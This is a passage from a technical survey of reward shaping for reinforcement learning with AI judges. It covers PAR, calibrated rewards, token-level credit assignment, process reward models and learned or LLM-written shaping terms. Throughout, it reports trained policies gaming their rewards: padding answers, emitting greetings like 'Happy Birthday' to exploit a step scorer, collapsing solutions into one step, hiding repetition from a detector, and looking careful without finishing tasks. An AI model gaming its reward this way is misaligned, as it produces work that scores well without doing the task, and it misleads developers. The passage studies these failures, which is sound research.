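| 8, 9, 10, 12 | −1.18, −0.51, 0.17, 1.52 | −1.63, 0.03, 0.65, 0.96 |

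In the group with both low and high scores, PAR works as intended, and the policy gains almost nothing by scoring 12 instead of 8. In the group where every score is high, the PAR rewards for 8 and 12 differ by only 0.0024, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.0009 turns this into an advantage gap of 2.6. Most groups look like this late in training, so the policy again has a full incentive to chase high scores. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this helps only when the rewards are nearly identical.

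Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's smaller effect under GRPO to the absence of a critic to stabilize. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be another reason. Developers can omit this division, as Raj and colleagues did when training their reasoning judge. Groups with only high scores then contribute almost nothing to training, and Razin and colleagues' concern about slow learning fully applies.

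### Calibrated probabilities as rewards

PAR's reward is the judge's estimate of the chance that a response beats the reference, but Fu and colleagues found that this estimate tracked actual win rates only up to about 0.8. Applying the sigmoid to a raw score without a reference is even less reliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that for one Skywork reward model, σ(r) predicted a 90% rate of correct answers when the true rate was 47%.

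The paper's authors, at the company FuturixAI, built a judge that answers the question "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?" with a probability. They ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results. They then adjust the average p using two constants fitted to 1,024 labeled answers:

reward = σ(1.036 · ln(p/(1 − p)) − 0.556).

This lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.85 and one of 0.5 to 0.36. The judge never sees the reference answer.

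They trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition math problems for 100 steps of GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and changed only the reward between runs. One alternative reward came from a judge of the same size that took its probabilities directly from the underlying language model, with the same averaging and kind of adjustment. The table shows results on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

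| Training reward | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.2% | 837 |
| random | 72.8% | 863 |
| language model's own probabilities | 75.5% | 856 |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 |

The random reward hardly helped, so the gains come from the judges rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Training with FuturixAI's judge made the answers about 26% longer, but training with the answer key lengthened them almost as much, so the extra length does not look like padding. Each result comes from a single run, and the 1.3-point lead of FuturixAI's judge over the language model's own probabilities could be chance. The judge did stay better calibrated on the policy's answers, with an average calibration error of 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for the language model's probabilities.

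The judge was less well calibrated on hard problems. In another run, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it had initially solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the same problems with the answer key. The judge's reward in this run also included partial credit for correct steps. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. The paper suggests recalibrating on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems.

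### Rewards from rankings

A reasoning judge that compares two responses doesn't naturally produce a score. Developers often use the probability it assigns to the name of the preferred response as the score, but once the judge has written out its reasoning, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discards the probabilities and counts wins. One version compares the responses in a GRPO group with one another and rewards each in proportion to its number of wins. The other compares each response with a few "anchor" responses from a fixed reference policy. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 comparisons, while the anchor version takes eight per anchor.

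An 8B Llama policy trained with GRPO and an 8B reasoning judge scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when the reward was the judge's probability, 38.7% when it was wins inside the group, and 39.4% when it was wins against anchors. When the judge made each anchor comparison eight times and the majority decided, the score rose to 41.3%. With a scalar reward model trained on the same preferences, the policy scored 33.2%.

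Within a group, the number of wins reflects only a response's rank, although Wang and colleagues argue that it reflects how much better one response is than another. If the judge ranks eight responses consistently, the best earns 7 wins, the next 6, and so on down to 0. The best response then always has an advantage of about 1.5, whether it is far better than the others or differs by a word. Anchors keep more information, but if a policy's responses always beat every anchor, they all get the same reward.

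Majority voting reduces random errors but can strengthen a bias. Suppose a judge that can't detect an error picks the longer answer 60% of the time, as labelers did in the invented length data. If it casts eight independent votes and a coin flip settles ties, the longer answer wins 71% of the time.

### The cost of tied scores

A judge that uses few distinct scores often gives several responses the same score. If it marks four equally weighted criteria true or false, only five totals are possible, so a group of eight responses must contain ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured the tie rate, which is the share of response pairs within a group that have equal rewards, and the uniformity rate, which is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. When all rewards in a group are equal, GRPO gets no gradient from the reward.

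In one example, six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The six tied responses form 15 of the 28 possible pairs, a tie rate of 54%. GRPO gives each of the six the same advantage, 0.47, so the policy learns to avoid the worst response but doesn't learn which of the six is best.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions with two judges. When the judges checked criteria one at a time with true-or-false verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs were tied and 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. Asking for all the verdicts in one call takes less compute but can produce many more ties. On scientific questions, this raised a 3B judge's tie rate from 26% to 64% for one policy and its uniformity rate from 3% to 34%. The policy's score on held-out questions fell only from 0.516 to 0.494, so training can still work with many ties.

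Ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts in every setting and better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with the stronger judge, a 20B model. But the ratings were not consistently more accurate. When a judge scores two equally good responses differently, it has to use something other than quality, possibly length or style.

### Why the spurious preferences remain

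A transform that preserves the order of the scores can't remove a judge's bias toward long answers. Scaling, the log-sigmoid and PAR all preserve that order, so best-of-N sampling selects the same response with any of them as it does with the raw score.

In reinforcement learning, such a transform can still change the resulting policy. In the earlier example, the judge scored a short correct answer at 1.0, a long wrong one at 1.2 and a long correct one at 1.4. PAR with r_ref = 1 turns these scores into 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. With β = 0.2, the long wrong answer gets 33% of the probability and the short correct one gets 26%. If the developer compensates for the smaller rewards by lowering β to 0.05, these shares become 25% and 9%, almost the same as with raw scores and β = 0.2.

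PAR has a larger effect when scores are far above the reference. For example, suppose a judge adds 0.41 points per 100 words and 2 points for removing an error, and a response starts at the reference score.

| Change to the response | Gain in raw score | Gain under PAR |
|---|---|---|
| first 100 words of padding | 0.41 | 0.101 |
| another 100 words after 1,000 words of padding | 0.41 | 0.005 |
| removing an error, no padding | 2 | 0.38 |
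| removing an error after 1,000 words of padding | 2 | 0.014 |

The incentive to pad fades but never turns negative. The incentive to remove an error also fades, because the sigmoid is applied to the total score regardless of how the response earned it. If a policy learns to pad before it learns to be correct, PAR can leave it producing long, wrong answers with little incentive to correct them.

In trained policies, reward shaping reduced the habits that judges over-reward but did not eliminate them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tracked two such habits, writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional such as a doctor or lawyer. Both were much less common after training with the log-sigmoid than after training on raw scores. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, the model trained with PAR gave answers 40% shorter than those from unshaped training but still 34% longer than those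 of the model before PPO. Some of the added length may have been useful detail.

A developer can also limit exploitation without changing the scores. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. They trained a 0.5B policy on grade-school math with a 1.5B language model as the judge. The policy reached 41% accuracy with this penalty, 24% with a KL penalty and 21% with neither. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may favor a reward maximum that is flat but wrong. A bonus that rises steadily with response length has no sharp peak, so the penalty may do little against it.

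The developer can remove the judge's length preference by subtracting 0.41 points per 100 words before applying the sigmoid, which cancels the bonus at every score. After the sigmoid, no fixed deduction works, because the bonus is 0.101 for the first 100 words of padding but 0.005 for 100 words added after the first 1,000. Deducting 0.101 per 100 words would cancel the bonus near the reference score, but it would penalize useful detail in answers that already score well.

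## Spreading a judge's score over steps and tokens

A judge usually gives one score to a whole response, which may be a thousand tokens long. GRPO turns that score into a single advantage and applies it to every token. If a solution scores badly because of one mistake, training makes its correct steps less likely along with the mistake. The correct steps also appear in solutions that succeed, so the policy can learn their value eventually, but only from many samples. The credit assignment problem is the task of working out which parts of a response earned its reward. PPO's critic helps somewhat, since a token that raises the critic's prediction gets credit, but the critic has to learn its predictions from the same whole-response scores.

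A developer can give more detailed feedback by dividing the judge's existing score among the parts of the response, which leaves the total unchanged. The developer can also use a process reward model, which gives each step a new score and so changes how much total reward a response can receive.

### Dividing one score among the tokens

When a reward model scores a response, its last layer combines information from all the tokens, using attention weights to set how much each one contributes. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the response's tokens in proportion to these weights, rescaled to add up to 1. In a response that scores 4, a token with a rescaled weight of 0.05 receives 0.2. The method, called Attention Based Credit, adds almost no computation because the reward model has already computed the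 weights.

An attention weight can't show whether a token raised or lowered the score, because it is never negative. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that calls some scenes disturbing but the story powerful and moving. Attention Based Credit gave much of the review's reward to the final period and almost none to the important words near the beginning.

SCAR instead measures what each part of the response adds to the score. It splits the response into tokens, phrases or sentences, blanks out some of these units and has the reward model score what remains. Let v(S) be the score when only the units in the set S remain, with v = 0 for an empty response. A unit's share is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. To compute it, imagine adding the N units one at a time, record how much the score changes when unit i arrives, and average over all possible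 orders:

share of i = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. Suppose a response has two sentences. The first scores 1.0 alone, the second scores 0.2 alone because it makes little sense without the first, and together they score 1.8.

| Order of arrival | First sentence adds | Second sentence adds |
|---|---|---|
| first, then second | 1.0 | 0.8 |
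| second, then first | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| average (the share) | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The shares always add up to the score of the full response, here 1.8. SCAR assigns each share to the last token of its unit. In the film review, "powerful" received 2.2 points and "moving" 4.0, while some tokens in the phrase about disturbing scenes received negative shares.

An exact calculation requires scoring every subset of units, which takes more than a million evaluations for 20 units. Cao and colleagues therefore use an approximation called the Owen value. They group neighboring units and, when computing one unit's share, keep or blank out each of the other groups as a whole. This way, the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of units.

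The SCAR paper compares its method with ordinary PPO and with a baseline that divides the score equally among all tokens. The table shows the average score of each method's responses to test prompts, as measured by the reward model used in training.

| Task | One score at the end | Equal shares | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
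| helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These are proxy rewards, and they overstate the improvement in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gain of 2.75 points on summaries corresponds to winning 94% of comparisons, but Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary PPO only 61% of the time. Gemini may judge summaries differently from the people who labeled the training data, which could explain part of the gap. For helpful answers, SCAR won 56% of comparisons.

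SCAR also needs a reward model that can score incomplete text sensibly. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, criticizes earlier methods because they score partial responses, which are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. SCAR's blanked-out responses have the same problem.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, avoid partial responses by using gradients. Their judge reads the full response and answers whether it meets a criterion, such as a point that a medical answer should cover. If the answer is "True", the method works in four steps:

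1. Compute the gradient g_t, which measures how the log-probability of the verdict would change with small changes to e_t, the list of numbers that represents token t inside the judge.
2. Take the dot product b_t = g_t · e_t, an estimate of how much the log-probability would fall if e_t were all zeros.
3. Turn these values into positive weights that add up to 1, α_t = exp(b_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(b_k/τ), where τ controls how unevenly the weights are spread.
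4. Give token t the reward α_t × w, where w is the number of points for meeting the criterion.

All of this takes a single backward pass through the judge. But the estimate in the second step is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token's numbers with zeros is a large change. The third step also discards the sign. With τ = 1, tokens with b = 2, 0 and −2 get 87%, 12% and 2% of the reward, so a token that made the judge less likely to output "True" still gets a small reward.

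Zhang and colleagues used a frozen copy of the untrained policy as the judge and a stronger model, Qwen3-30B, to grade the results. On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, an 8B Llama policy scored 68.9 with Grad2Reward and 65.9 with ordinary GRPO.

### What stays the same when the shares add up

If the shares add up to the judge's score, every complete response earns the same total as before, so each policy's average reward and the best policy stay the same. Chan and colleagues' basic version adds the shares to the original score, which doubles every total and so acts like halving β. They also describe a weighted average of the two signals that keeps the total fixed.

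Chan and colleagues base their guarantee on the theorem about potential-based shaping, which requires a potential that depends only on the current state. Their potential is the final score multiplied by the attention weights so far, so it depends on text that the policy hasn't written yet. Cao and colleagues claim the same guarantee for SCAR, whose shares also depend on the finished response.

The difference matters because PPO credits a token only with the rewards that come from that point on. This is usually safe, since an action can't change rewards already received. But when a method divides the score of a finished response among its tokens, later tokens change the shares of earlier ones. Suppose two responses begin with the same 100 tokens and both score 1, but one is 200 tokens long and the other 1,000. If every token gets an equal share, the first 100 tokens get 0.5 in the short response,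 leaving 0.5 for the rest, but only 0.1 in the long one, leaving 0.9. PPO would therefore favor the longer continuation, even though both responses have the same total score. Grad2Reward's version of GRPO also counts only later rewards, so it can have the same problem.

Crediting every token with the response's total score would solve this problem, but it would also remove any benefit of dividing the score, because the total is the same however the method divides it.

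The division also depends on the zero point of the reward model's scale, which is arbitrary. With Attention Based Credit, if a response scores −1, the tokens that receive the most attention get the most negative rewards. If the developer adds 2 to every score, the same tokens get the most positive rewards.

### How a bias reaches particular tokens

Dividing a judge's score among the parts of a response also passes on the judge's mistakes to those parts. Suppose a judge takes off 2 points for a wrong sentence and adds 0.41 points for 100 words of padding. A response with both gets a score of −1.59. If the other responses in the group score higher, ordinary GRPO makes every token of this one less likely, including the padding. SCAR assigns −2 to the wrong sentence and +0.41 to the padding, so it rewards the policy for padding even in a bad answer.

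More precise credit speeds up the learning of whatever the judge rewards, including spurious features such as padding. The policy can therefore learn to pad from fewer samples, even though the judge's preference for padding is no stronger than before.

Correcting the judge's score before spreading it works better with SCAR than with Attention Based Credit. With SCAR, if the developer subtracts 0.41 points per 100 words from every partial score, the padding's share falls to zero. With Attention Based Credit, the same correction lowers the total, but the padding still gets the fraction set by its attention weights. SCAR's shares also show which phrases the judge rewards, which can help a developer find a bias.

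### Adding up the scores of steps

A process reward model can detect a faulty step even when the final answer happens to be right. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked whether each step of a math solution was correct. Developers had already used such models successfully to choose among finished solutions, usually by ranking each solution by its worst step. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards instead, which invites padding:

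| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| flawed, with filler | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.78 | 0.2 |

The sum favors the flawed solution because each harmless filler step adds 0.9. The average would also favor it if there were more filler, for example 20 steps instead of four. Adding filler can't raise the minimum.

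Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, credits the worst step and all the steps before it with the worst step's score, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get nothing. In practice, PURE replaces each step's score r_i with

r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

and then adds up the new scores as usual. A small T gives almost all the weight to the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the sound solution in the table gets a total of 0.84 and the flawed one gets 0.20.

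In one example from training, the policy wrote three planning steps and then six solution steps, with the first error in step five. The process reward model scored the planning steps highly. Summing the scores gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave every solution step negative credit. Training on these credits would teach the policy to plan without solving anything. PURE gave every step a small negative credit, and the first wrong step received the lowest, −0.32.

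### What happened in the PURE experiments

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 math problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on summed step scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five math benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. PURE's runs stayed stable for longer and produced these results:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
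|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 39.5% |
| answer key | 48.3% |
| process reward model, with PURE | 49.3% |
| both, with answers to 10% of the problems | 53.3% |

PURE also needed about 30% as many training steps as training with the answer key to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. The 4-point advantage of the combined reward over the process reward model alone comes almost entirely from AMC23, a small set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The combined reward was better by 2 and 3 points with the two other Qwen models.

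These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, but the process reward model did not stay reliable. At step 270, its rewards rose while accuracy on the training problems fell sharply. The policy had begun writing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so it scored the greeting as a harmless first step before it could detect that no solution followed. Taking the minimum may contribute, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run that relied on the process reward model alone.

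The policy also exploited the baseline that training subtracts from each reward. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other responses from each step's reward. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1.0 in total and a one-step solution loses 0.1. The policy learned to put its entire solution into one step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps separately. They fixed this by applying the baseline to tokens instead of steps.

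Combining the process reward model with an answer key did not prevent every failure. In a run with doubled process rewards, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, some long and highly repetitive responses had begun to reach the correct answer. The answer key gave them full credit, and the process reward model did not penalize the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it. When the researchers gave repetitive answers a reward of zero, the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

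### Phasing out the step scores

Step scores may be most useful early in training, before the policy has learned to exploit them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) tested this on an agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, that edits movie trailers. The agent has four types of task: selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. The last type, called Fine Cut, took the untrained model an average of 87 turns, compared with 15 to 22 for the others.

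In outcome-only training, GRPO uses only the score of the finished work. In two other runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash also judged every turn, and the researchers added its normalized score to the advantage with a weight of 0.5. The weight stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates in one run, while in the other it stayed there for 20 updates and then fell to zero over the next 10.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts that ran out of budget |
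|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| decaying process weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process scores kept rising, but the outcome scores fell after update 30. The agent looked at more frames, reasoned for longer and corrected itself more often, all of which the turn judge encouraged, but it often ran out of budget before delivering anything. Summing can't explain this, because the researchers compared each turn only with the same turn in other attempts at the task. The agent could raise its process score by making each turn look careful, even if it got no closer to finishing.

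Reducing the weight to zero kept much of the early benefit. Most of the gain over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut. The average score on the other three types was 0.568 with the decaying weight and 0.559 with outcomes alone, a difference too small to mean much on 55 test tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that step scores help more on Fine Cut because attempts at it mix good and bad turns. In the untrained model's attempts at Fine Cut, 17% of turns were good and 36% were bad, while in the other types good turns outnumbered bad ones by more than three to one.

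The researchers chose the schedule after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. Another task may need a different schedule, and a developer can find it only by tracking an outcome score that the process judge doesn't influence.

### Asking whether a step made progress

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, kept the weight of their step scores fixed and still got large gains. They used a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. It estimated the probability that each of an agent's steps made progress toward completing the task. They subtracted the average over all attempts at the same task from each probability, divided by the standard deviation, and added the result to GRPO's advantage.

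With a 1.5B policy, success rose from 66% to 90% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and from 59% to 72% on WebShop, a simulated online store. At the start of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups. The step scores still gave information about the task in those groups, where the outcome gave none.

Fan and colleagues note that their step scores are not potential-based shaping and can change what the policy learns. The wording of the question limits the damage, because a step that repeats an earlier one or has no effect gets a low score. When they replaced the model with a simple rule that gave 1 to any valid, non-repeated step that had an effect, the agent spent more time looking around and checking its inventory. After 60 rounds of training, it succeeded in 11% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37% for GRPO without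 step scores and 72% with the model's scores.

On WebShop, the same averaging that had worked on ALFWorld trained the agent to keep searching instead of buying. An untrained agent often buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored below the average step and its searches scored above it. Training on these differences made all purchases less likely, including good ones. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. A developer can spot this problem before training by checking whether the actions needed to finish a task have below-average scores.

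### When finer credit adds noise

Some methods derive step scores from outcomes and need no labels for individual steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second language model with a form of DPO to prefer an agent's better attempts to its worse ones. The reward for an action is

β log [π_φ(action) / π_old(action)],

where π_φ is the second model and π_old is a recent copy of the policy. An action earns a positive reward if it is more typical of the better attempts than of the policy's usual behavior. If a biased judge decides which attempts are better, the step rewards will inherit its bias.

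Liu and colleagues also tested whether smaller units work better. On WebShop, the success rate was 76.6% with outcome rewards alone, 82.0% with a reward for each token and 89.1% with a reward for each step, which may contain many tokens. They report only one run per setting, but the three methods ranked the same on a box-pushing puzzle. They attribute the result to noise in the token rewards. If 100 tokens each have an independent error of 1 point, the error in their average is 0.1 points. Averaging would not remove a systematic preference, such as one for certain phrases.

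Self-distillation, which Hong and colleagues used to train judges, can also provide token rewards for an agent. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give written advice about the task to a frozen copy of the agent, which rescores each token that the agent wrote without the advice. Tokens that the advised copy scores as likelier than the average for their step get a positive reward, and the others get a negative one. The rewards within a step add up to zero, so longer steps don't get a larger total reward. This does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, which would require a fixed potential. The advised copy may also give a token a high score merely because the wording is familiar. To limit this, the method reduces the token rewards when the copy's confidence isn't associated with better outcomes.

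Zhao and colleagues also trained their video editor by self-distillation without any reward. When the advised copy saw reference answers, the editor scored 0.277, about the same as the untrained model's 0.284. When the advised copy saw suggestions for each turn, the editor's score fell to 0.044 and its reasoning shrank from 644 to 59 characters per turn.

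## Learning the shaping automatically

Researchers wrote most of the shaping terms described so far by hand, and Qian and colleagues' adaptive weights only rebalance terms that people chose. A model can instead learn the shaping term from data or write it as a program. This saves work, but a learned term can pick up spurious preferences just as a judge can, so it needs some check against the real task.

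### MeRLa's learned term

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces MeRLa, which adds a learned number M to a reward model's score r:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + αM(x,y), with α = 0.3.

A neural network with fewer than a million parameters computes M. Its inputs are the embedding of the prompt, the embedding of the response, and the difference between the two. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. The embeddings come from a frozen copy of the reference policy, so the same response gets the same M throughout training. When Chu took them from the policy being trained instead, the final length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.7 points lower.

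Chu trains the network before reinforcement learning begins, on preference pairs from 64 auxiliary tasks, and then freezes it. The training combines three losses:

- The task loss is the Bradley–Terry loss for the shaped score r′. It falls as r′ separates preferred responses from rejected ones.
- The entropy loss favors a wide range of shaped scores within a batch, to keep M from becoming a constant.
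- The conservation loss is the squared distance between M and the nearest sum of potential differences. Chu includes it to keep the best policy unchanged.

The table shows the results of training an 8B Llama model with GRPO, with and without the learned term.

| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with MeRLa |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.58 | 9.14 |
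| MATH, accuracy | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| IFEval, instruction following | 74.8% | 81.2% |

With PPO, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 78.6% to 85.2%. MeRLa also helped when the base reward was richer, adding 4.2 points with a process reward model and 3.5 points with an ensemble of five reward models for different qualities. All these win rates are unusually high. Chu's Llama model scored 61.0% before any of this training, while Huang and colleagues' 8B Llama model reached only 34.5% after theirs. Comparisons within Chu's experiments are therefore more informative than comparisons with other work.

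### Testing the guarantee

Chu states a theorem that MeRLa leaves the best policy unchanged, because M is a sum of potential differences over the tokens of the response. Without discounting, this means that

M(x,y) = Φ(x,y) − Φ(x),

where Φ(x,y) is the potential of the finished response and Φ(x) is that of the bare prompt. Chu's proof concludes that the policy can't affect this sum because it depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the response that the policy writes, and MeRLa doesn't set its potential to zero, as Grześ's rule requires.

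Suppose a judge gives 1.0 to a short correct answer and 1.2 to a long wrong one. If their final potentials are 2.0 and 0.5 and the prompt's potential is 0, the shaped scores are 1.6 and 1.35, so the correct answer now scores higher. If the final potentials are swapped, the shaped scores are 1.15 and 1.8, and the wrong answer's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.65. If both final potentials were zero, the two scores would change by the same amount and the wrong answer would keep its lead of 0.2.

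The conservation loss doesn't prevent such changes, because any function of the prompt and the response fits the formula for M if the potential is unrestricted. The potential can equal the desired value of M at the finished response and zero everywhere else. Even a bonus of 0.41 points per 100 words would then have a conservation loss of exactly zero. Chu reports a final loss of 0.0034 and infers that the term hardly changes how the reward ranks responses, but a low loss can't establish that.

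If M satisfied the theorem, it would depend only on the prompt and would cancel in both GRPO and the task loss. MeRLa's gains must therefore come from changing the score differences between answers to the same prompt, which can change the best policy. M acts as a second, smaller reward model added to the first.

Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only when the conservation loss is zero, and finds that the remaining departure from potential form seems beneficial. This is plausible because a term that doesn't change the judge's optimum can't correct the judge's preferences. But a term that can correct those preferences can also strengthen them or add new ones. Removing the conservation loss lowered the win rate by about 3.2 points, so the loss may still help by limiting what the network learns.

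The entropy loss is no safeguard either, because it favors varied scores whether or not they reflect quality. Its effect is also unclear. It is supposed to spread the scores out, but on 2,000 held-out pairs the shaped scores had a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.80 for the original scores.

Chu did not test whether MeRLa reduces any particular spurious preference. The length-adjusted win rate corrects for length when GPT-4 compares the answers, but it doesn't show whether M favors long ones. M learns from preference pairs, so it can pick up a length bonus as an ordinary reward model does. As evidence against reward hacking, Chu reports that the policy's wording became 23% more diverse and that GPT-4 graded it higher for honesty and safety, which are useful signs but don't isolate a spurious feature.

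MeRLa is general in that one network covers many kinds of prompt. Performance improved with the number of auxiliary tasks and leveled off at about 64. Chu also tried three base rewards, but only one policy model.

### A learned potential that ends at zero

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a potential for language models that does meet the theorem's condition. They train a model to predict, at every token, how much of the response remains. If n tokens remain, the target is −(1 − γⁿ), which lies between −1 and 0 and reaches 0 when the response ends.

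With γ = 0.99, the potential is −0.63 when 100 tokens remain and −0.39 when 50 remain. A token that cuts the expected remainder from 100 to 50 earns a shaping reward of about 0.24, so the policy gets immediate feedback on choices that bring the response closer to its end. But the discounted shaping rewards for a whole response, whatever its length, add up to −Φ(x), so they can't cancel a judge's length bonus.

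*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the discount factor in the shaping term must match the one in the return. If a developer used this potential with γ = 0.99 but trained the policy without discounting, each additional token far from the end would add almost 0.01 to the total reward, so a potential meant to reward finishing would instead reward length. Zhang and colleagues present this use of their model only as theory and have not trained a policy with it.

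### Potentials from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko used a learned potential to train simulated robot arms to open doors, press buttons and operate kitchen appliances. The robot earns 1 point for each step in which the object is in its goal position and nothing otherwise, so an untrained robot may make many attempts without earning any reward.

To guide the robot, the researchers show a vision-language model a short description of the goal and two images from the robot's attempts, and ask it to pick the image that shows more progress. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these choices gives each image a score s. The potential is 0.9σ(s), except at the end of an episode, where it is zero. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the 1-point reward for reaching the goal. As the robot explores, they collect more choices, update the potential and recompute the shaping rewards for past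 steps.

Müller and Kudenko used small models, with 8 or 16 billion parameters, whose judgments were often poor. The models were right 75% of the time for opening a microwave, 59% for pressing a button and only 48% for opening a drawer, while always picking the same image would have been right 49.5% of the time. The 16-billion-parameter model also chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons, even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

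The potential nevertheless sped up learning in all five main tasks. The researchers compared it with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns a reward from a model's judgments, and added the sparse task reward to the learned one to make the comparison fair. Using the learned reward directly helped in two tasks but interfered with learning in the other three, where errors in the labels could lead the robot to settle on a worse policy.

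In another test, they replaced the vision-language model with labels of a chosen accuracy. Labels that were right 60% of the time were enough to speed up learning. When every label was wrong, the robot started slowly but still learned to open the door. In the kitchen tasks, learning was slower and less reliable.

This method works despite bad judgments because the original reward is correct. The simulator tracks whether the door is open, and the potential doesn't change which policy is best under that reward. If a developer used a learned judge as the original reward, the method would preserve the best policy under the judge's scores, including any padding that raises those scores.

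The method can be applied to a new task with little more than a description of its goal, although the kitchen tasks also needed a more detailed prompt. Müller and Kudenko measured one spurious preference, the bias towards the second image, but did not examine which visual features increased the learned potential.

### Reward code written by a language model

A language model can also write the shaping term as a program. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python functions that compute an agent's reward at each step. The main tests used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After a 500-episode trial, a program checked the results for signs of trouble, and the language model revised its code, up to three times.

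Two failures recurred in the first drafts. Some functions gave small rewards so often that together they outweighed the reward for finishing. One gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Other functions used the environment's interface incorrectly, for example by using the number for one action in place of another. Less often, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

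The checking program warned of reward hacking if the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time. If the average shaped reward and the success rate were both below 0.1, it warned that the shaping might be too weak. The table shows success rates after full training on three of the tasks.

| Task | No shaping | First draft | Revised code | Written by hand |
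|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |

Revision helped a great deal on two tasks, but on LavaGap the agent did best without any shaping. The warnings explain less of the improvement than they appear to in the table, because the revision prompt also included a general list of common mistakes. With the list but no warnings, success was 88% on DoorKey-8×8 and 71% on KeyCorridor, compared with 69% and 12% with neither.

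Wang and colleagues then gave the list and a full description of the interface to the model that wrote the first draft. They tested three language models on two tasks, and revising the draft produced no statistically reliable gain in any of the six combinations. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the language model about likely mistakes before it writes the code.

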